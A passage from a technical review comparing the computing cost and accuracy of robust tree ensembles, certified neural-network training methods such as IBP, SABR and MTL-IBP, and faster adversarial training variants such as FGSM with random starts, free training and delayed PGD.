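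On unaltered data, ordinary boosting was less accurate overall than the other methods, which had similar accuracy. On the wine, German credit and Adult datasets, ordinary forests were also about as robust as the specialised methods. Gerlach and colleagues had tuned every model for accuracy under attack as well as ordinary accuracy, which can make even a standard forest harder to fool. But ordinary forests remained vulnerable on the malware and fraud data, where attacks cut their accuracy from 58% to 41% and from 77% to 10%, respectively. The choice of ε was meant to allow 10% of attacks to succeed, but many more did on both datasets, so the size of the gains there should be treated with some caution.

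The training times exclude verification, the search for an attack on each test example. Gerlach and colleagues used the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, which can prove that no successful attack exists. Exact proofs are generally possible for tree ensembles but rarely for large neural networks. The search took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and models that took longer to train did not necessarily take longer to verify. GROOT and heuristic forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Robust Boost took about a tenth as long to verify as to train, and TREANT as little as a thousandth on Ionosphere, but their faster verification usually did not make up for their slow training.

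Verification time matters even more when a developer has to verify each candidate model while searching for good settings. In a separate test, it rose roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. Boosted ensembles were generally faster to verify than forests, but Gerlach and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from tree size and how much from how the methods choose splits.

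Gerlach and colleagues call all the robust methods "adversarial training", although GROOT, TREANT and the heuristic change how the learner chooses splits and generate no adversarial examples. The only method in the study that altered the training data used random noise. They left out retraining on directed attacks as redundant because they thought the other methods already choose splits for such data. That is plausible for a single tree. In a forest, GROOT builds each tree as if it were attacked separately, while adversarial boosting searches for one altered input that fools the whole ensemble. Robust splitting may therefore protect against combinations of changes that no single input can contain, and a timed comparison with adversarial boosting could show whether this added protection lowers accuracy.

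## Neural networks with proven bounds: certified training against adversarial training

Exact proofs of robustness are rarely practical for large neural networks, because the time needed can grow exponentially with network size. Certified training is a family of specialised algorithms that produce networks whose robustness is easier to prove. PGD training minimises the loss on the perturbation its attack found, while certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss over every permitted perturbation. The leading methods need about as much computation for training as PGD does, but checking the finished network can take longer than training it, and the network is usually less accurate on clean images.

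### Bounding the loss from above

A network's margin over a wrong class is its score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. If every margin stays positive under all permitted perturbations, the prediction is robust. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. Exact verifiers are far too slow to run on every training batch, so certified training uses a quick one, which may put the lowest possible margin below its true value. The loss calculated from these pessimistic margins cannot be lower than the true worst-case loss:

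$$
\ell(\text{attack})\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \ell(\text{certified margins}).
$$

PGD training reduces the loss under the attacks it finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the worst-case loss can stay high. Certified training reduces an upper bound that the worst-case loss cannot exceed. This bound can be much higher than the true worst-case loss, and training then reduces accuracy to protect against something no attacker could do.

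### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest quick verifier, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every unit. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, each of which replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU), and its output is the margin *m*:

$$
h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1-h_2 .
$$

For the input (0.5, 0.3), the hidden units are 0.8 and 0.2 and the margin is 0.6, so the prediction is correct. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.2, IBP works as follows:

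1. The first input lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. Their sum lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and their difference between −0.2 and 0.6.
3. After the ReLU, *h*₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.6.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The prediction is robust because the true lowest margin is 0.2, but IBP cannot certify this because its lower bound on the margin is negative. The bound is too low because IBP combines the lowest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.3, with the highest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.7, and no single input can have both values. The true worst-case logistic loss is 0.598, but the IBP bound is 0.798.

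IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, because in each layer it multiplies the midpoints of the intervals by the weights and the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. The first hidden unit has a midpoint of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and a half-width of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so its limits are 0.4 and 1.2.

Training on this bound changes the weights so that the crude calculation becomes more accurate, but this restricts what the network can learn. Training can also be unstable because the intervals are usually very wide at the start, so developers begin with ε at zero and raise it gradually. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the original method needed hundreds of epochs for this stage. Later researchers shortened it by starting from smaller weights and penalising wide intervals.

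### Semidefinite and linear relaxations

Some of the first certified training methods used tighter bounds and much more computation. In 2018, Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang published a method, limited to networks with one hidden layer, based on a semidefinite relaxation. The worst-case attack on such a network involves products of unknowns. Their method replaces these products with the entries of a matrix and requires only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This makes the problem convex, but the matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit, which gives about 1.65 million entries for 784 pixels and 500 hidden units. They used the dual to avoid solving the full program at every training step, but each time they still had to compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of that size.

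Semidefinite bounds remain hard to scale. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, mentions a 2024 method that its developers could test only on synthetic toy data.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, also in 2018, used a linear relaxation, which works for deeper networks. It replaces each ReLU with straight-line limits. In the small network above, the input to *h*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so *h*₂ cannot lie above the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at those two ends:

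$$
h_2\le 0.75\,(x_1-x_2+0.2).
$$

Since *h*₁ is *x*₁ + *x*₂ here, the margin is at least 0.25*x*₁ + 1.75*x*₂ − 0.15. The lowest value of this bound is 0.10, at the input (0.3, 0.1), which proves that the prediction is robust. The bound is tighter than IBP's because it keeps *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the formula to the end, which removes part of the contradiction.

Solving a linear program for every image in every batch would take too long. Any valid solution to the dual program gives a correct bound, so Wong and Kolter found one with a calculation similar to a backward pass. But the straight lines for a unit depend on that unit's limits, so every hidden unit needed a calculation through the earlier layers, and the computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units. Their follow-up paper with Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen estimated these limits with random projections, which made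 the growth linear. The training bound then became an estimate, and calculating it still took much more computation than an ordinary pass.

Tighter bounds are also often worse for training. Mao and colleagues report that IBP, the least precise relaxation, is still the most effective for training. They cite earlier research that attributes this to the tighter bounds' losses, which can jump or change sharply after a small change in the weights.

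### CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

CROWN-IBP uses IBP to bound every hidden unit, then works backwards from the output with linear relaxations to get a tighter final bound. This avoids a separate calculation for every hidden unit, but the looser intervals inside the network make the final bound less tight than one from a full linear relaxation. The original version also needed a calculation for each class. A later change, loss fusion, bounds the loss directly, which avoids repeating the calculation for each of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 images.

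SABR applies IBP to only part of the permitted set. It runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation, then calculates interval bounds for a small box around it. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained with a limit of 3/255 and a box a tenth as wide in every direction. The smaller box gives much narrower intervals, so controlling them reduces accuracy less. But the result is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a worse perturbation could lie outside the box.

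MTL-IBP calculates the PGD loss and the IBP loss and takes a weighted average:

$$
(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}} .
$$

In the small network, an exact attack would give a loss of 0.598 and IBP gives 0.798, so with α = 0.01 the training loss is 0.600. This is below the IBP bound and is not guaranteed to be at least the worst-case loss, since PGD may underestimate that loss. Mao and colleagues used α = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255.

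SABR and MTL-IBP use the same kind of attack as PGD training, but they are still specialised algorithms because a developer has to change the loss.

Since neither method minimises a true bound, an exact verifier has to prove robustness after training. Most such verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem whenever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. In the small network, only *h*₂ has such an input. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the margin is 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.2. Otherwise *h*₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.4. One split therefore proves the prediction robust and finds the exact minimum margin. With 20 such units, there could be more than a million cases.

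Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers at ε = 2/255. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent:

| Training method | IBP verifier | CROWN-IBP verifier | Branch and bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

A quick check proves almost everything that can be proved about the IBP network, but almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy only if the developer has enough computing time to run the slow verifier.

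### Training cost and certification time

Mao and colleagues express the computation per batch in units of T, one ordinary training pass, with M attack steps:

| Method | Computation per batch |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary training | T |
| PGD | (M + 1)T |
| IBP | 2T |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T |
| SABR | (M + 2)T |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |

By these formulas, SABR and MTL-IBP need only one T more than PGD with the same attack. The figure for MTL-IBP may be slightly low, because it seems to leave out the pass that calculates the adversarial example's loss. But MTL-IBP often works best with a single attack step. Mao and colleagues found that more steps reduced its certified accuracy in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

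They also measured training and certification times for a network with seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters, known as CNN7. Each cell gives the hours for training, then for certification:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 7.8 / – | 18 / – | 28 / – |
| IBP | 3.3 / 36 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 19 / 1.4 |
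| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 / 53 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 56 / 3.6 |
| SABR | 6.7 / 44 | 11 / 18 | 31 / 5.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 / 75 | 6.1 / 16 | 42 / 1.4 |

The times for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were measured on a different graphics card, so only times within a column are comparable. IBP was the fastest to train in all three settings. SABR took 0.6 to 1.1 times as long as PGD, and MTL-IBP took 0.3 to 1.5 times as long. The differences are partly due to the attacks, since PGD used ten steps at 8/255 and MTL-IBP used one.

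The formulas predict these times only roughly. M includes restarts, and Mao and colleagues ran each attack three times, so for a ten-step attack the formulas predict that PGD training would take about 15 times as long as IBP at 8/255, but it took less than six times as long.

Certification took longer than training for every method on CIFAR-10 except CROWN-IBP at 8/255, where the two times were almost equal. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, certification took 7.5 times as long as training. The verifier first tried two quick methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, and used branch and bound only on images they could not certify, for up to 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues explain that certification takes long at 2/255 because exact verification certifies the most additional images there. In the other settings, the quick methods often certify most of the provably robust images.

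A developer who wants proofs has to repeat certification whenever the network changes, so each new version also needs computing time for verification.

### Accuracy on the same networks

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with PGD as well, which allows a direct comparison. They also included EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training that takes an extra gradient step. They tested the networks from adversarial training with AutoAttack, and the certified ones with PGD and an attack based on branch and bound, which they consider about equally strong. Each cell gives clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy in per cent:

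| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 88.7 / 72.4 / ≈0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / ≈0 | 46.8 / 33.2 / ≈0 |
| EDAC | 89.2 / 72.4 / ≈0 | 79.0 / 42.5 / ≈0 | 46.8 / 33.2 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.3 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.8 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.3 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 65.6 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 36.1 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.2 / 21.0 |
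| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 28.5 / 27.7 |

The zeros for adversarial training are estimates, because Mao and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The PGD network may still be robust. At 2/255, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from nearly zero to 72.4%, while the MTL-IBP network's must lie between 64.4% and 67.7%.

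PGD was clearly more accurate on clean images, leading MTL-IBP by about 10 percentage points at 2/255, 24 at 8/255 and 11 on TinyImageNet. It also had higher empirical robust accuracy at the two smaller limits. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP did about as well as PGD under attack. EDAC did better than both but took about twice as long to train as PGD.

The tie at 8/255 depends on how well the researchers trained the PGD network. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, trained the same type of network with ten-step PGD and measured 40.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.9% in the benchmark. Their IBP network scored 29.4%, compared with 35.5% in the benchmark. The training schedules differed, so a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence for either strategy.

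Certified training came closer to PGD on MNIST, where the task is easy for a network of this size. With ε = 0.1, TAPS, which uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest, reached 99.2% clean and 98.5% certified accuracy. PGD reached 99.5% clean and 99.0% empirical accuracy, so the gap was about half a percentage point or less on both measures.

### Using certified training to improve empirical robustness

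Most developers test their networks with attacks and never compute a proof of robustness. De Palma and colleagues asked whether certified training could also help these developers match the robustness of multi-step PGD training with less computation. They had noticed that networks trained with more attack steps had lower IBP losses, even though PGD training does not use IBP. Reducing the IBP loss directly might therefore replace some of the attack steps.

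Training on single-step attacks can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network withstands the attack used in training but not stronger ones. One study combined interval bound propagation (IBP) with N-FGSM, an attack that adds random noise and takes one gradient step, in the hope that narrow intervals would prevent this failure.

Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

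$$
\ell_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\ell_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.
$$

This matters when the IBP loss is very large. If the attack loss is 1, the IBP loss is 10 billion and α is 0.1, the MTL-IBP formula gives about a billion, which would overwhelm training, while Exp-IBP gives 10. De Palma and colleagues also proposed ForwAbs, which passes the interval widths through the absolute values of the weights and ignores the ReLUs. Its penalty takes one forward pass, whereas IBP needs two.

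Five-step PGD (PGD-5) needs 6T per batch under the (M + 1)T rule, and ten-step PGD (PGD-10) needs 11T. A single-step attack with an IBP loss should need only 3T or 4T. The measured times are consistent with these estimates, as Exp-IBP and ForwAbs both trained faster than PGD-5 and PGD-10 on CNN7 and on a five-layer version.

Accuracy improved only in some cases. With an 18-layer residual network and a short schedule of 30 epochs, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs all beat PGD-5 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 24/255, in less time. But they lost a lot of robustness at 12/255, partly because the researchers reused settings tuned for 24/255. On the two smaller networks, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs beat PGD-5 at 20/255 and above, and Exp-IBP matched PGD-10 on the five-layer network at 24/255.

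De Palma and colleagues then trained CNN7 for 160 epochs. The table gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, over five runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP alone | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| N-FGSM | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| PGD-5 | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
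| PGD-10 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |

IBP uses no attack in training, yet it beat PGD-10 at 24/255 with 16.7% accuracy under attack, nearly all of it certified. Its lead at 16/255 was within the variation between runs. Exp-IBP beat PGD-5 in all three CIFAR-10 settings. At 24/255, it scored 14.8% when trained with the single-step attack and 16.5% when trained with PGD-5.

These wins have little practical value by themselves. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that always predicts the same class scores 10% under any attack. At 24/255, the best network scored less than seven percentage points above that. Tuning for AutoAttack accuracy also reduced clean accuracy considerably, although De Palma and colleagues found that other settings could prevent catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 with little loss. At 8/255, the limit most researchers use for CIFAR-10, PGD-10 was still the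 best method in the table.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, multi-step PGD performed best with every network tested. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ForwAbs gave a small but consistent improvement over N-FGSM on the residual network. Adding MTL-IBP there caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, which did not occur with N-FGSM alone.

### Comparing methods by their Pareto fronts

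A developer can tune most certified training methods towards clean or certified accuracy. A table with one network per method may therefore reflect the balance each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared the methods' Pareto fronts. A network is on its method's Pareto front if every network from that method that beats it on one measure does worse on the other.

Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 training trials, in three runs of 100. An automated search used the results so far to pick the settings for the next trial, including the learning rate, the length of each training stage and the weight of the certified loss. The search estimated certified accuracy with quick verifiers. They then checked a selection of the best networks with αβ-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

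The table shows examples from their fronts for CNN7 next to the benchmark results of Mao and colleagues, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Setting | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 71.4 / 55.5 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 82.0 / 64.1 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
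| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At the two smaller limits, SABR was usually best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed only modestly. IBP and CROWN-IBP did best there for high clean accuracy, with one IBP network reaching 62.2% clean and 28.3% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has made little progress at larger limits since the first IBP methods. Much of the apparent progress came from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly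 tuned old ones.

IBP and CROWN-IBP improved partly because the search often restored a technique that their original versions used and later researchers had dropped. The technique mixes the clean loss with the certified loss and shifts the weight between them during training. The best networks kept a high weight on the clean loss.

The improved scores are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, as is common in this field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set taken from the training data, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255. The earlier results in the table have the same problem.

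The study did not include PGD training, so it does not measure how much of the gap between the two strategies would remain if both were tuned equally carefully. At 2/255, the SABR network with the highest clean accuracy had 83.1% clean and 60.0% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was still below the 88.7% that PGD reached in the benchmark.

Certification also took much longer than training in this study. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 300 trials took 237 hours, or about 47 minutes each, on a much faster graphics card than those in the benchmark. Certifying one network took about 131 hours, at an average of 47 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. On TinyImageNet, each trial took about 5 hours and certifying a network took 104 hours, whereas Mao and colleagues certified their MTL-IBP network on that dataset in 1.4 hours. The two studies used different verifiers and settings,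 and Kaulen and colleagues gave much less weight to the IBP loss, which probably made their networks harder to verify.

A few difficult images seem to account for much of this time. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total time for all MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. Certified accuracy fell slightly, but the fronts contained mostly the same networks. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers design methods for quick verification instead of giving the verifier ever more time.

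### Deeper networks and larger datasets

IBP's error grows exponentially with depth, because each layer starts from the exaggerated intervals of the layer before. If each layer doubled their width, seven layers would make them 128 times as wide, and 18 layers about 262,000 times. De Palma and colleagues found an even larger difference in practice, with the IBP loss of their 18-layer residual network before training more than 10 billion times that of their five- and seven-layer networks. They could not train the 18-layer network with IBP alone using its usual training method, and MTL-IBP achieved almost no accuracy that IBP could certify. Exp-IBP reached nearly 20% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it greatly reduced accuracy under attack.

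Extra width does less harm than extra depth. Kaulen and colleagues tried five network designs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and a CNN7 with twice as many filters per layer gave very good results for all four methods. Some standard CNN7 and five-layer networks were also on the combined fronts, but Kaulen and colleagues do not mention any nine-layer networks there. They stopped the verifier after 300 seconds per image in this test, which may have favoured smaller networks. The wider network increased the search time for MTL-IBP from 237 to 409 hours.

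More classes also make certification harder, because the network has to keep a positive margin over each wrong class. De Palma and colleagues think this explains the poor results on CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes, but researchers usually test it at only 1/255. At that limit, the best MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 30.7%, not far below the 33.2% empirical accuracy of the benchmark's PGD network. However, they had tuned the MTL-IBP network on the test images with many more trials. It also had only seven layers and classified images 64 pixels wide.

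## Cheaper replacements for the attack loop in neural network training

PGD training avoids the long certification runs that proofs require, but it is still slow. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs on two V100 graphics cards. Ordinary training took 2.2 hours, and training with ten-step PGD took 14.7 hours. Nearly all of the difference comes from the attack loop, which makes repeated passes through the network before each weight update.

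Some researchers keep adversarial training but shorten the attack loop or skip it for part of the run. Others replace adversarial training with a different objective or solver. The simplest change is to take one attack step instead of seven or ten. This saves about as much computation as the specialised algorithms do, but the resulting robustness can collapse suddenly.

### Single-step attacks with random starts

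FGSM, the single-step attack that is exact on a linear classifier, needs 2T per batch, compared with 8T for seven-step PGD (PGD-7). For several years researchers dismissed FGSM training because the networks it produced withstood FGSM but not PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found that a small change could prevent this. For each batch, their version works as follows:

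1. Give every pixel a random starting perturbation between −ε and ε.
2. Run one forward and backward pass to find the direction that raises the loss for each pixel.
3. Shift each pixel by 1.25ε in that direction, and clip any perturbation that exceeds ε.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed images.

"Fast is better than free" compares several versions of single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts. Training with a step of ε from a zero start gave 0.00% robust accuracy. A random start raised this to 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 1.25ε raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 2ε brought it back to 0.00%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbations gave 42.4%, so starting away from zero seems to matter more than how the starting point is chosen.

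Both failing versions change every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, ε. A step of ε from zero always ends at ε or −ε, and a step of 2ε reaches one of these limits from any starting point. With a step of 1.25ε from a random start, a pixel reaches the limit 62.5% of the time and otherwise stops short of it. Wong and colleagues suggest that the failing networks overfit to a narrower threat model, in which every perturbation has the maximum size.

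Wong and colleagues describe single-step training as equally effective as PGD training, but their results only partly support this. Their single-step result of 46.1% matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD-7 in 2017, on another network and under a weaker attack. When Wong and colleagues gave PGD-7 the same modern training schedule, it reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. The (M + 1)T rule predicts a ratio of four, not almost six, so the two runs probably also differed in their number of epochs.

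That schedule accounts for most of the speed-up. It came from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, and combines half-precision arithmetic with a learning rate that rises and then falls, so that training needs fewer epochs. PGD-7 took Mądry and colleagues 4,966 minutes, about 72 times as long as the 69 minutes it takes with this schedule, although the change of network explains part of the gap. The paper's headline comparison of 6 minutes with 80 hours therefore overstates the saving from the single-step attack, because any form of adversarial training can use the same schedule.

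The method also works when ε limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each pixel. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, a 50-layer residual network took 1.2 hours to train on CIFAR-10 without attacks, 2.9 hours with one-step attacks and 9.1 hours with seven-step attacks. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of about 258,000 photographs, training took 17.7, 39.8 and 127.5 hours. Under 20-step PGD attacks, the networks trained with one step were more accurate than those trained with seven when the perturbations were small, but less accurate when they were large.

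### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0.00% scores are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks collapses. De Palma and colleagues tried to prevent this with interval bounds. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls to almost zero after a particular epoch, from robust overfitting, in which it declines gradually late in training.

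It can happen because FGSM assumes that the loss rises in a straight line between the original image and the edge of the permitted set. Suppose the loss after a fraction *s* of the full step is

$$
\ell(s)=0.5+4s-4.2s^2 .
$$

At the original image the loss is 0.5 and rising steeply, so FGSM takes the full step. But the curve bends downwards, and at *s* = 1 the loss is only 0.3, so the network appears to handle this attack well. A multi-step attack that moves a quarter of the way at a time would reach *s* = 0.5, where the loss is 1.45. Training on the full step does not reduce that peak, and a network can lower its training loss by bending the curve further.

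*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls an input an abnormal adversarial example when the attack lowers the loss it was supposed to raise. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, while the network is only slightly distorted, so they can serve as a warning and can also be penalised during training.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. The 2025 work on cross-class features found that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share, such as, perhaps, the wheels of cars and trucks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. In this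 account, the network learns to treat the single-step perturbation as a trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. These explanations may be compatible, since weight drift could be how a network comes to forget shared features or rely on a trigger.

### Remedies and their extra cost

A random start adds almost no computation, but it does not always prevent the collapse. De Palma and colleagues' N-FGSM networks still collapsed at ε = 24/255. A larger permitted set lets the loss curve more between the image and the edge of the set.

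Stopping early saves time but lowers accuracy on clean images. Wong and colleagues applied it to both of their failing versions and recovered 39% to 40% robust accuracy in eight or nine minutes. Clean accuracy was only 71%, compared with 84% for the version with a random start and a step of 1.25ε.

Other remedies choose a more informative starting point. Zhao and colleagues describe starts taken from the previous batch, from the same image in the previous epoch, or from a running average of past gradient directions. None of these needs an extra pass. However, starts from earlier epochs require storing a perturbation for every training image, or about 150 million numbers for CIFAR-10 and about 190 billion for ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. Training programs also usually apply new crops and flips in each epoch, so a stored perturbation may no longer line up with its image. *Efficient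 Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* uses additional functions to carry perturbations from one epoch to the next.

The 2025 work on abnormal adversarial examples adds a penalty on them to the training loss and reports that this eliminates catastrophic overfitting and improves robustness with negligible additional computation. The low overhead is plausible because the program already calculates most of what the penalty needs. Interval-based penalties take 3T or 4T. Two-step PGD also takes 3T, so a remedy that takes 3T has to outperform it as well as plain FGSM to be worth using.

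### One gradient for the model and the attack

An ordinary backward pass computes the gradients of the loss for the weights in every layer. Continuing the pass to the input also gives the gradient for the pixels, with little more work. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Ali Shafahi and colleagues use the same backward pass to update the weights with one gradient and the perturbations with the other.

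Each pass gives only one attack step. To build up stronger perturbations, the program trains on the same batch *m* times in a row, which takes *m* times as much computation per batch, and then uses the final perturbations as the starting point for the next batch. The developer divides the number of epochs by *m*, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training. With *m* = 8, a run of 80 epochs becomes ten sweeps through the data, with eight consecutive updates on each batch.

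On CIFAR-10, free training with eight replays of each minibatch (*m* = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8% with free training and 45.8% with PGD-7. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 25.9% and 22.8%. More replays increased robustness up to about *m* = 8 but reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from two replays to eight raised robust accuracy from 33.9% to 46.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%.

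Gupta and colleagues object that a developer may need several runs to find a good value of *m*, which uses up part of the saving. But Shafahi and colleagues got similar robustness with eight and ten replays, so the search need not be very fine.

Free training adds no computing time only when compared with a long ordinary run. With the DAWNBench schedule, it took 21 minutes to reach 46.2%, while single-step training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Wong and colleagues also doubt that the perturbations from one batch are a meaningful starting point for the next, which contains different images. They think free training works mainly because those perturbations are not zero, which would make it a roundabout form of single-step training. Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models this way, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline with eight replays and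 ten epochs.

YOPO (You Only Propagate Once) reduces the computation within the attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that, with the weights fixed, the perturbation interacts directly only with the first layer. YOPO therefore uses a full pass to calculate the gradient at the first layer's output, then holds that gradient fixed for several attack steps that recompute only the first layer. The held gradient becomes less accurate as the perturbation changes, so YOPO has to recompute it periodically.

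Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, timed YOPO at 790 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 and PGD-7 at 1,269 seconds. By that ratio, YOPO needs about 5T if PGD-7 needs 8T. Shafahi and colleagues trained the same wide network as YOPO's developers and reached 48.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about the same as the developers' best result of 47.98%.

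### Attacking later or less often

A network with random weights has no stable decisions for an attack to exploit. Gupta and colleagues saved the weights from each epoch of a PGD training run, generated adversarial examples against each set, and tested the finished network on those examples. It classified the examples from early epochs almost as well as clean images. The attacks became effective only around the first drop in the learning rate, when the weights begin to settle.

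Their method, delayed adversarial training, therefore starts with ordinary training and switches to PGD when the training loss levels off. With the wide residual network, it cut training time from 14.7 to 7.8 hours and raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.5% to 49.7%. These times imply a switch at about epoch 86 of 155, which averages roughly 5.5T per batch instead of 11T. On a 50-layer network, training time fell from 6.8 to 3.7 hours, and robust accuracy was almost unchanged at 41%.

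The switch from clean to adversarial images has to come before the learning rate drops. A network that has already converged on clean images adapts poorly to adversarial ones, and both clean and robust accuracy suffer. The time saved also depends on a long early phase. With a schedule about half as long, training time fell by only 28%, from 9.5 to 6.8 hours.

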